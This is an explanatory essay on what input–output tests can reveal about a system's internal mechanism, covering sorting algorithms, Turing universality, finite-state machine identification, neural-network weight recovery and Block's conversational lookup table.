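# Whether a system's internal mechanism can be inferred from its behaviour, and its behaviour from its mechanism

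## What does it mean for one system to emulate another?

A system's behaviour is the outputs it gives for every possible sequence of inputs. Its mechanism is the internal states, parts and steps that turn those inputs into outputs. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers of mind often have good access to only one of these. A psychologist can record a person's answers but cannot watch the reasoning that led to them. An engineer can read every number inside a neural network and still not know what it will do with a new input. How much we can infer about one from the other depends on what we assume. Insertion sort and quicksort, two ordinary computer programs for putting numbers in order, illustrate the difficulty.

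Insertion sort, like many people arranging a hand of cards, takes the numbers in a list one at a time and slides each to the left past any larger ones. Starting from 3, 1, 4, 2, it moves the 1 past the 3, leaves the 4 where it is, then moves the 2 past the 4 and the 3. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, say the 3, puts the smaller numbers (1, 2) on one side of it and the larger (4) on the other, then sorts each side the same way. Both programs return 1, 2, 3, 4, and both sort every other list correctly too. Someone who sees only the lists going in and coming out cannot tell which program is running. Counting the steps would help, because on a thousand shuffled numbers insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons on average and quicksort about 11,000. But the count is part of a program's behaviour only if one decides to include timing among the outputs.

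Two systems are input–output equivalent if they give the same output for every input, whatever happens inside them. They are strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same algorithm. Insertion sort and quicksort are input–output equivalent but not strongly equivalent, and even their input–output equivalence depends on the inputs. When sorting a list of people by age, insertion sort keeps two forty-year-olds in their original order, whereas the usual quicksort may swap them.

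Cognitive psychologists took up the distinction because they want theories of how people think, and a program can match people's answers by a different process. Dawson, in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, illustrates this with ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s. ELIZA fitted incoming sentences into templates and built its replies from the pieces, yet some people were hard to persuade that they were not talking to a human. The illustration is loose because a few convincing exchanges are far from matching a person's output for every input.

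Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives a more exact definition. Two input–output equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states can be paired one to one so that whenever one procedure would take the system from state A to state B, the other would take it from A's partner to B's partner. Buller borrows an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer answers each of the numbers 1 to 5 with the number itself and answers 6 with 126. One program computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another computes the same product and then adds 2n − n, so it gives the same output for every input. Flanagan was inclined to accept either as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer passes through, and he seems right, since the computer either doubles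 n and then subtracts n or it does not. Anyone can keep adding idle steps like these, so a behaviour that has one algorithm has indefinitely many.

An algorithm also needs an architecture to run on, such as a Turing machine, a programming language or a neural network of a given design. An architecture is a fixed framework within which one can build many mechanisms. It supplies the primitives, the operations that the system can perform without breaking them into smaller ones. Physics or physiology explains how the primitives work. Following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, Dawson calls two systems strongly equivalent only if they share both an algorithm and an architecture. Two computers that run quicksort on different primitives do not meet this standard, though they meet the looser one, which requires only the same algorithm.

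Whether two mechanisms count as "the same" depends on how finely we describe them. A programmer can write insertion sort as one loop inside another, or as a procedure that calls itself on a shorter list. Both versions can make the same comparisons in the same order, and most programmers would call both insertion sort, though the processor's instructions differ. The usual vocabulary for these levels of description comes from the vision researcher David Marr. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) sets out his three levels. The computational level covers what a device computes and why, the level of algorithm and representation covers the steps and the symbols they operate on, and the level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. The two sorting programs are the same at the computational level but differ at the level of algorithm and representation.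 Cooper and Peebles also note that purely computational accounts yield no predictions about response times, because they don't specify the steps.

### Universal machines

One system emulates another when it reproduces the other's behaviour through a mechanism of its own. The general result about emulation comes from Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and scanned symbol, and specifies the symbol to write, the head's move and the next state. *The Myth of the Turing Machine* (Eliasmith, 2002) gives the table for an adder with four states. The adder turns 110111, which represents 2 and 3 separated by a 0, into 11111. It replaces the 0 with a 1, moves to the right-hand end, erases a 1 there and returns to the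 start. Given the input 101, it halts after eight steps.

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) showed how to write such a table as a string of letters, with semicolons between the rules, and put it on a tape. A single machine, the universal machine, can then read that string and produce what the described machine would have produced. It first marks the place on the tape that records the described machine's current state and scanned symbol. It then compares each rule, starting from the last, letter by letter with the marked record until it finds a match. It prints a 0 or a 1 if the matching rule requires it, writes out the described machine's next complete configuration, and begins again. None of these operations is addition, but the universal machine adds when the adder's rules are on its tape.

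Turing also noted that a description never corresponds to more than one sequence of outputs, but the same sequence has many descriptions, because one can always add irrelevant lines to the table.

When the universal machine emulates the adder, the adder's successive configurations all appear in order on the universal machine's tape, so an observer who ignores the marking and copying in between will find the adder's own algorithm there. The two machines are strongly equivalent at that coarser level, but not at the level of single steps. Universality by itself therefore shows only that a system's outputs do not determine its basic steps. Showing that outputs do not determine the algorithm either requires examples such as the two sorting programs or, at the extreme, a lookup table, which stores the answer for every input instead of computing it.

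Emulation takes extra time because the emulator must search and copy for every step of the original. If the original runs for T steps, a simple universal machine takes a number of steps roughly proportional to T². A faster construction from the 1960s takes at most C × T × log T steps, where C depends on the original's alphabet, tapes and states but not on the length of the input. For a run of a million steps, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so the slowdown is at most a factor of 20C instead of about a million. For forty years, the only known bounds on the emulation time of very small universal machines grew exponentially. Woods and Neary then proved that the small machines of Marvin Minsky, Yurii Rogozhin and others need only polynomial time, which means at most some fixed power of T.

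Similar results exist for transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, consider transformers whose size stays the same however long the input is. Such transformers can emulate any Turing machine if they are allowed to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. In earlier constructions, the number of written steps needed for each step of the Turing machine was at least proportional to the memory the machine uses. Li and Wang reduce that number considerably. These are mathematical constructions, in which someone chooses the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to produce the emulation. They are not evidence that a trained language model works this way.

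### What universality covers

People discussing emulation often conflate a theorem, a thesis and a claim about nature. Turing's theorem is that a single Turing machine can emulate every other. It applies only to Turing machines.

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in the 1930s, says that a Turing machine can compute every function for which an effective method exists. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps, and that a person could in principle follow with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. There is good evidence for the thesis. Church's own definitions, one using recursion and the other a calculus of repeated substitution, are very different from Turing's machines, but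 Church, Turing and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that all three pick out the same functions of positive integers. Nobody has proved the thesis in the same way, because the idea of an effective method is informal, and Turing conceded that arguments for it must be, fundamentally, "appeals to intuition". His own argument began with a human clerk, called a "computer" in 1936, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind.

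Neither the theorem nor the thesis implies that a brain, or any other physical system, does only what a Turing machine can compute. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's complaint that modern writers on the brain commonly think Turing's results do imply this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* likewise places the relation between abstract computation and physical systems outside the mathematical theory. The distinction matters because uncomputable functions exist. All programs can be numbered with whole numbers, but there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so some real numbers have digits that no program can generate. Whether anything in nature uses an uncomputable function is a question for physics and biology.

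Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, gives the example of long division. He does it by following an algorithm, and the Church-Turing thesis and Turing's theorem are enough to show that a digital computer can run the same algorithm. Discovering how the brain works by simulating its unconscious processes requires an extra premise, that many of those processes are also computations. This is a claim about brains that no result in the theory of computation establishes, though it may seem reasonable.

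According to the argument from emulation, a different mechanism could always produce the same behaviour, so one cannot infer the mechanism from the behaviour alone. For systems that are already programs, including neural networks on digital computers, this argument requires only the universality theorem and, if the question is which algorithm a program uses, examples like the sorting programs. Extending it to everything a person could do by rote requires the Church–Turing thesis. To argue that a program could stand in for a brain, one must also assume that the brain's outputs are computable. This is a fairly modest assumption, since it leaves open how the brain produces them.

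*The universality of computation and mind design space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person can work through the steps of any Turing machine and so could simulate any artificial mind. The poster asks how this fits with doubts about whether humans could understand such minds. The premise is sound for any AI that runs on a digital computer, but the step from simulating a mind to understanding it is much weaker. Suppose a system performs a hundred billion multiplications for each word it produces, and a person takes ten seconds over each multiplication. The person would need about 32,000 years to work out a single word, and would then have every intermediate number but perhaps no idea why the system produced that word.

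### Eliasmith's objection

Eliasmith's objection to how philosophers use universality also rests on speed. He argues against functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of the relations among its inputs, outputs and internal states, whatever it is made of. Functionalists often cite Turing machines in support, since a Turing machine is defined by a table of rules that doesn't specify silicon or nerve cells. Eliasmith accepts that minds are computational, but denies that function can be separated from implementation as cleanly as this argument requires.

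Suppose two machines can both work out whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. One takes less than a second, while the other, whose architecture does not suit the task, takes nearly ten minutes. A foe could destroy the slower machine before it finishes. Both machines compute the same abstract function, but only the faster one can recognise an enemy in any useful sense. Timing also matters for a machine that catches baseballs, which will miss the ball unless it passes through its states at the right moments.

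The example is convincing, and it depends on what the description of behaviour includes. If it includes the time of each output, the fast and slow machines are no longer input–output equivalent, and the universality theorem no longer guarantees an emulator, because it allows the emulator to produce its outputs later. Timing therefore rules out some candidate mechanisms, but it may leave more than one, since different algorithms can take equally long.

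Eliasmith goes further and cites Andrey Kolmogorov for the claim that two implementations are not usefully equivalent unless they are almost identical, but this overstates Kolmogorov's result. His theorem says that switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program that produces a given output by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of an emulator. It doesn't cover the number of steps a program takes.

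His other argument is harder to answer. Suppose an investigator finds two versions of the four-state adder, one built in silicon and one out of water pipes, without the plans for either. Measuring electrons in one and water molecules in the other will yield two enormous, different tables of states, and the investigator may never find the four states the designers intended both adders to share. With enough freedom over what to count as a state, the investigator could also find an equivalence between either adder and an unrelated machine. Eliasmith concludes that claims of equivalence are untestable for unfamiliar systems such as the brain. This conclusion has less force for a manufactured computer, because its design documents specify which voltages stand for which symbols. Still, the argument shows that full access to a system's parts is not enough to determine the level at which to describe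 its mechanism.

### Approximation by neural networks

A universal machine reproduces its original exactly. Neural networks offer a looser kind of match. A universal approximator is a family of models that can match any function of a stated kind as closely as one likes, and in 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that quite simple neural networks form such a family. The networks have one hidden layer, meaning a single row of units between input and output, and compute

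g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

where σ is the response curve of each unit and the a's, w's and b's are adjustable numbers. The theorem has conditions. The target f must be continuous. The inputs must come from a closed and bounded region, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. The response curve must be of a suitable kind: Cybenko's proof covers continuous S-shaped curves, and Hornik and his colleagues allowed any curve that climbs from 0 to 1 without falling back. Later proofs added the now common max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. Finally, there is no ceiling on N, the number of hidden units. Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε above zero, some network stays within ε of f throughout the region.

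Take f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, and join its points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 with straight segments. The result is a network with ten hidden units:

g(x) = 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.2·[max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, x − 0.2) + … + max(0, x − 0.9)].

Between neighbouring points p and p + 0.1, the segment lies above the curve by (x − p)(p + 0.1 − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the network's error is at most 0.0025 from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the network continues along its last segment, with slope 1.9. At x = 3 it gives 1 + 1.9 × 2 = 4.8, but the correct value is 9.

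The theorem establishes that a good enough network exists, but gives no useful limit on its size. For x² the size is no problem, since a hundred segments reduce the error to 0.000025. But with ten inputs and ten intervals along each, the same method divides the region into ten billion cells. Other constructions may do far better on a particular function, but one has to show this case by case. The theorem also does not imply that training, which gradually adjusts the weights to fit examples, will find a good enough network.

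A network's answers from 0 to 1 do not determine its answers outside that range. If we add an eleventh unit, c·max(0, x − 1), to the network above, the answers from 0 to 1 stay exactly the same whatever the value of c, because the unit contributes nothing for any x up to 1. At x = 3 it contributes 2c, so the network gives the correct 9 when c = 2.1 and gives 0 when c = −2.4. Training examples from between 0 and 1 cannot correct c, because changing c does not affect the error on any of them. The trained network's answer at 3 therefore depends on its starting values and the rest of the training method, that is, on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some of the functions that fit its data over others.

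This raises two questions. The first is what an observer can infer about a system's mechanism from its outputs, given that other mechanisms could always produce the same outputs, and which assumptions about size, speed, simplicity or architecture would help. The second is what an investigator can predict about a system's behaviour from its mechanism. A complete description of a machine determines its outputs, but an investigator may know only the architecture, or may have the complete description and still be unable to work out what the machine will do without running it.

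## What can input–output tests reveal about a mechanism?

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used thought experiments to study what an experimenter can learn about the inside of a sealed machine by feeding it symbols and noting its outputs. The machine has a finite number of states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and the incoming symbol determine the next state. The experimenter knows all this, and knows which symbols the machine accepts, but has not seen the table of states.

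Suppose a machine receives 0s and 1s, and outputs 1 when it has received an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough. A 1 switches the machine from one to the other, and a 0 leaves it where it is. A second machine has four states and counts the 1s modulo 4, which means that it counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again at 0. It outputs 1 in states 1 and 3, and 0 in states 0 and 2. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 has this effect on them:

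| Symbol received | Two-state machine | Four-state machine | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 3 | 1 |

No other sequence distinguishes them either. Because four is even, restarting the count after every four 1s never changes whether the count is odd or even.

### The smallest machine

To remove the redundant states, we first drop any that the machine can never reach from its starting state. We then group the remaining states by their outputs. If some input symbol sends two members of a group to different groups, we separate them, and we repeat this until no group needs splitting. States still in the same group are indistinguishable, so we can merge them into one.

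Grouping the four-state counter's states by output gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 sends every state in one group to the other. Neither group splits, so merging the states within each group produces the two-state machine. If the counter instead outputs 1 only in state 0, so that it reports multiples of four, the initial groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. An input of 1 sends state 3 to state 0 but keeps states 1 and 2 within their group, so state 3 must be separated from them. An input of 1 then sends state 2 to state 3, which is now in a different group, but sends state 1 to state 2, so states 1 and 2 must also be separated. All four states remain because reporting multiples of four requires keeping track of the remainder.

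The procedure reduces all machines with the same behaviour to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states, because behaviour alone defines those states. Call two input histories interchangeable if any continuation produces the same outputs after either one. For the parity machine, 1 and 111 are interchangeable, but 1 and 11 are not. Any machine with a given behaviour must be in different states after two histories that are not interchangeable, and the smallest machine has exactly one state for each class of interchangeable histories.

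The tests therefore show that the machine in the box has at least two states, and that its state after an odd number of 1s always differs from its state after an even number. But the machine may count modulo 4 or modulo 6, or contain a clock that never affects the output. All of these machines reduce to the same two-state machine, so the tests identify the class of machines that behave this way, but not which of them is in the box. Choosing the smallest because it is simple requires a further argument for preferring simplicity.

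Testing can also destroy the information the experimenter wants. Moore proved that even when some experiment can distinguish any two of a machine's states, there may be no single experiment that always reveals which state it started in. Suppose a machine outputs 0 in states A, B and C, and 1 in state D. Input 0 sends A and C to D, and B to A. Input 1 sends A and B to C, and C to D. If the experimenter begins with 0, machines that started in A and C both end up in D, and no later test can tell them apart. Beginning with 1 loses the difference between A and B in the same way. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics. An experimenter who has several copies of the machine in the same state, or a reset button, can avoid the problem by trying both inputs.

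### Bounds on the number of states

An experimenter who can reset the machine and knows that it has at most *n* states can determine its whole behaviour with a finite set of tests. If two such machines behave differently, their outputs differ on some input sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 symbols. This follows from running the sorting procedure on the states of both machines together. Sorting by output gives at least two groups. Each later round looks one symbol further ahead, and the procedure stops when a round adds no new group. There are at most 2*n* states, and so at most 2*n* groups, which means that at most 2*n* − 2 later rounds can add one.

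There are 4⁸ × 2⁴ possible tables for a machine with four states and two symbols, or slightly more than a million. The experimenter can determine the machine's behaviour by trying all 64 sequences of six symbols and noting the output after each symbol. A tight bound on the number of states can also determine the mechanism. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most two states, and finds that it outputs parity, then it must be the two-state parity machine, since no other machine that small behaves this way.

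The tests can't supply the bound on the number of states, and a realistic bound may be too large to be useful. A chip with only 20 bits of memory can have about a million states, so the guarantee requires trying all sequences of about two million symbols, which nobody could do. Without a bound, no finite amount of testing is enough, because Moore proved that after any finite experiment, other machines would have given the same results but behave differently on some untried input.

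Such a machine can be small. Suppose one reports parity as before, unless the first 40 symbols after a reset match a particular code, in which case it outputs 0 for ever. It needs only 43 states. Forty track how much of the code has matched, two report parity after a mismatch, and one outputs 0 after the complete code. There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, about 1.1 trillion, so a tester who tries a thousand per second needs almost 35 years to try them all. A tester who tries a million codes at random has less than one chance in a million of hitting the right one. If a million random tests reveal no fault, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in every million codes trigger one, but that is compatible with one bad code in a trillion.

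### Angluin's algorithm

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that finds the smallest machine efficiently. It uses two kinds of question. The first is an ordinary test of what the machine in the box outputs after a given sequence. The second is whether a proposed machine behaves exactly like the one in the box. If it doesn't, the investigator must be given a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

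For parity, the investigator first tests the empty sequence, 0 and 1, and gets the outputs 0, 0 and 1. The history 1 gives a different output from the empty history, so it must have a separate state. The investigator then tests 10 and 11, which give 1 and 0. These outputs match the two states already found, so after five tests the investigator can propose the two-state parity machine. If the box holds that machine or the four-state counter, the answer is yes and the search ends.

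If the box holds the 43-state machine, the investigator receives a counterexample that begins with the secret code, adds it and all its opening segments to the list of histories, and continues testing. Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so if the smallest machine that produces the behaviour has *n* states, the investigator can make at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. The number of ordinary tests grows only polynomially with *n* and the length of the longest counterexample.

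Ordinary tests alone cannot match this, because the secret code could always be the last one the investigator tries. But only someone who already knows the machine's complete behaviour, or can examine its mechanism, can reliably answer the second kind of question. Angluin showed that random tests can replace these questions if the investigator accepts a weaker result, a machine that is probably right about most sequences from the same random source. For the 43-state machine, random tests would almost certainly lead to the plain parity machine.

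### Linear systems

Knowledge of the architecture can narrow the alternatives even when a system has infinitely many states. Rudolf Kalman, an electrical engineer, worked out how this applies to linear systems in the early 1960s. The internal state of such a system is a list of numbers x, and two equations describe how the state responds to inputs u and produces outputs y:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

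A linear system with fixed matrices A, B and C is minimal if no system with fewer internal variables has the same behaviour. In Kalman's theory, input–output behaviour determines a minimal system up to a change of coordinates. If two minimal systems that start at rest give the same outputs for all inputs, some invertible matrix T converts one into the other by replacing A with TAT⁻¹, B with TB and C with CT⁻¹.

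A minimal system contains only parts that the input can affect and that can affect the output. Other systems can contain any number of additional parts that input–output tests don't reveal. For example, no test at a circuit's terminals will reveal a capacitor that the input charges but that has no connection to the output. Nor will a test reveal an uncharged capacitor that is connected to the output but that the input cannot charge. If that capacitor held some charge at the start, its discharge would appear in the output, which is why the theory assumes that the system starts at rest.

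Even for the minimal part, a change of coordinates can alter what most people would call the mechanism. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give an example with two variables and no external input:

dX₁/dt = −aX₁ + bX₂,  dX₂/dt = cX₁ − dX₂.

We might think of a drug that passes between the blood (X₁) and other tissue (X₂), where doctors can measure only the blood. Eliminating X₂ leaves one equation for the measured variable:

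d²X₁/dt² + (a + d)·dX₁/dt + (ad − bc)·X₁ = 0.

Perfect measurements of X₁ determine a + d and ad − bc, but not the four separate numbers. If a = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 4, the two combinations are 7 and 10. They are also 7 and 10 if a = d = 3.5 and b = c = 1.5. With suitable starting amounts in the tissue, both sets of numbers give identical blood measurements. If the doctors learn d from another experiment, they can work out a and the product bc, but still not b or c.

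Kalman's framework allows more alternatives, because the output can be any weighted sum of the internal variables. The solutions of the equation with 7 and 10 are sums of two exponential decays, at rates 2 and 5. A sensor that measures the total of two substances decaying separately at these rates could therefore produce the same record. We can infer the two rates from the outputs, but not whether the parts interact.

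### Neural networks

Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, used Kalman's kind of theory to study whether a network's outputs determine its weights. In the same year, Héctor Sussmann proved that they do, up to two symmetries, for networks with one hidden layer and the response curve tanh, which is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. One can reorder the hidden units, or reverse the sign of everything going into and out of a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For ten hidden units, these operations give 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, settings of the weights with exactly the same behaviour. No other network of this kind with ten or fewer hidden units behaves the same way.

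Sussmann's theorem applies only to networks without redundant units. Every hidden unit must respond to the input and affect the output, and no two units may compute the same function, or the same function with opposite sign. Otherwise the weights are not unique. If two identical units have outgoing weights of 3 and 5, the output depends only on their sum, 8, so weights of 4 and 4 would give the same output. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) uses such a counterexample to explain why these theorems need conditions.

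Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) shows that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a tanh network with any number of layers determines its weights and its number of layers and units, up to the obvious symmetries. This requires conditions like those in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*: no weight or threshold may be zero, the thresholds in a layer must differ in size, and the ratio between two weights leaving the same unit must not be a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1, but a network in which an engineer has set many weights to exactly zero violates them.

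Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar result for networks with feedback, whose units influence one another continuously over time. These networks closely resemble Kalman's linear systems apart from the response curve, but their behaviour determines their weights far more tightly. In a linear system, one can replace two internal variables with their sum and difference, then adjust the matrices to keep the behaviour the same. In a network, each variable passes separately through a curve such as tanh, and tanh(x + y) is not tanh(x) + tanh(y), so mixing the variables generally changes the behaviour.

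### Finding a network's weights by testing it

An observer can detect hidden units with the response max(0, z), known as ReLU, directly from the outputs. The ten-unit approximation to x² in the previous section consists of straight segments. Its slope rises by 0.1 at x = 0, and by 0.2 at each of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. One hidden unit switches on at each corner, so an observer can find all ten units by locating the corners and measuring the changes in slope. The observer cannot determine the order of the units, nor their scale, because 0.2·max(0, x − 0.1) is the same function as 0.1·max(0, 2x − 0.2). The optional eleventh unit, which had no effect on inputs from 0 to 1, produces a corner at x = 1 that the observer can find by trying larger inputs.

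*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extends this idea to networks with many inputs and layers. The corners become surfaces in the space of inputs, one for each unit. A first-layer unit's surface is flat, while a later unit's surface bends where it crosses that of a unit in an earlier layer. The weight between the two units can be worked out from how much it bends. The algorithm searches along random lines for points where the slope changes and fits a flat surface at each one. If tests far from that point show that the surface is still flat, it belongs to a first-layer unit. The algorithm follows the remaining surfaces to their crossings to work out the deeper layers.

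The theorem behind the algorithm shows that an investigator can recover the architecture and all the hidden weights and thresholds, up to the order and scale of the units. It assumes a fully connected ReLU network that gives exact outputs for any inputs the investigator chooses. Crossing one of the surfaces must always change the function the network computes, and the surfaces of any two connected units must intersect. The theorem also excludes some networks that random weights would produce with probability zero.

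The requirement that surfaces intersect rules out much more than that. If one unit is off whenever the unit it feeds is on, a small change to the weight between them never affects the output, so no test can determine that weight. In small experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered with very small errors the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of these networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, and a network's owner could defeat it by adding noise to the outputs.

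The uniqueness theorems apply to networks whose outputs match exactly. Adding the two units 1000·max(0, x) and −1000·max(0, x − 0.000001) to a network changes its output by at most 0.001, even though their weights are large. The theorems therefore do not establish whether two separately trained networks that give roughly the same answers use the same circuits, the small sets of components that carry out particular tasks.

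They also assume that the box contains a network. A programmer could instead store the corners and slopes of the x² approximation in a table and calculate each output from the matching straight line. This program would give exactly the same outputs as the ten-unit network, so an investigator who assumed a ReLU network would wrongly conclude that it had ten hidden units.

### Equations with an unknown part

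Scientists often know part of a mechanism and want to learn the rest from data. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, study equations in which a small neural network replaces one unknown function. They ask whether the function is identifiable, meaning that only one function is consistent with the available kind of data and the stated assumptions. They simulated all their data, so they could compare their answers with the truth.

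In their simplest example, a substance promotes its own production at a rate A(X), which depends on its concentration X, and decays in proportion to X:

dX/dt = A(X) − dX.

The true A rises and then levels off. When Loman and Baker assumed the correct formula for A and estimated only the numbers in it, they recovered both A and the decay rate d. When they replaced A with a neural network, the model fitted the data just as well, but repeated fits produced many different functions, and a wide range of decay rates fitted equally well. Even unlimited, perfect data determine only the difference A(X) − dX, so increasing d by 0.5 and adding 0.5X to A changes nothing observable. For example, if d = 1 and A(2) = 3, the concentration grows at 3 − 2 = 1 when X = 2. With d = 1.5 and A(2) = 4, it also grows at 4 − 3 = 1.

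An assumption about the production function A can remove the ambiguity. If production must level off at high concentrations of X, adding a multiple of X to A would violate that requirement, so A and the decay rate d are both unique. The weaker assumption that production never falls as X rises excludes decay rates below the true one but allows all those above it.

Adding a second substance to the model also helps. Suppose X promotes the production of Y, Y promotes the production of X, and both decay at the rate d:

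dX/dt = A(Y) − dX,  dY/dt = X − dY.

Loman and colleagues prove that perfect measurements of Y alone determine both A and d. The second equation gives X = dY/dt + dY, and putting this into the first gives

d²Y/dt² + 2d·dY/dt + d²Y = A(Y).

The unknown function depends on Y but not on how fast Y is changing, so it cannot compensate for a change in the term 2d·dY/dt. That term therefore determines d, and the rest of the equation then determines A. Perfect measurements of X alone would also suffice under mild conditions. But with a limited number of noisy measurements of X, Loman and Baker found wide ranges for both unknowns. The ranges were considerably narrower when they measured both substances.

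A wrong assumption can also make the answer look more certain than it is. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate was not proportional to the number of infected people, then fitted several models using only the number infected. The standard model, which assumes proportionality, matched the data closely. It also gave a narrow range for the recovery rate, but the range was centred on the wrong value, and the model predicted too large an outbreak. The version with a neural network in place of the infection rate gave a range consistent with the true value. The standard model's error was fairly small, but it could not be seen from the close fit. Behaviour identifies a mechanism only within an assumed class, and the outputs used to choose a mechanism from that class may not show that the class is wrong. Counting the people still susceptible could have exposed the mistake,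 because the standard model's predictions of that number were substantially off.

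## Do limits on size and speed rule out emulators?

A lookup table can reproduce any finite piece of behaviour without using the original mechanism. To turn an adding program into a table, a programmer runs it on every pair of numbers it accepts and stores the answers. A table for one-digit numbers needs 100 entries. A table for ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰, because each of the two numbers can take 10¹⁰ values. At 35 bits per answer, this table would fill about 22 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The method that children learn at school needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and adds two ten-digit numbers in ten lookups.

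A pocket calculator that correctly adds any two ten-digit numbers cannot be looking up whole answers. We can infer this without opening it if we know that nothing of its size can store 10²⁰ entries. In the previous section, an experimenter needed a limit on the number of states in a sealed machine. Testing could not supply that limit, but physics and engineering sometimes can. Such a limit rules out a rival mechanism only if the rival is much larger or slower than the original, and many emulators are not.

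### A table for conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a lookup table for conversation. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

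Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a large enough team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's replies make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, the team might write the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge responds with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

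The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he can play well.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one kind of process, searching an enormous list of ready-made replies, does not amount to intelligence. He doesn't require the process to be human, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently.

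### Whether the table could exist

With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, strings of 1,000 characters. Most are gibberish, but leaving those out does not help much. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block guesses, arbitrarily by his own admission, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. The programmers can save space by arranging the table as a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and a single reply to each. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which reduces the total to about 10⁷⁵⁰. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰.

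Block's main answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent case of sensible replies without intelligence is enough to refute it. This seems right for a definition, but it doesn't help someone find out what is inside an actual system that has just held a good conversation.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants Block's point in principle and takes up this practical question. He argues in two steps, first inferring from a sample of conversations how a machine would handle the ones that never took place. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks some at random. The chance that it handles more than 75 out of 100 is below about 1 in 500, and for more than 750 out of 1,000 the chance is around 1 in 10²⁷.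 A machine with such a record can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations. A table that covers half of them is still exponentially large, because each additional character multiplies its size.

The second step compares that size with what the universe can hold. Shieber allows one bit of storage for each smallest physically meaningful volume, and rounds the total up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations passes this limit after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the number would pass the limit after 800 words. A table needs branches only for the judge's words, so the whole conversation, including the machine's replies, could be somewhat longer than Shieber's figures suggest,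 but it would still be short.

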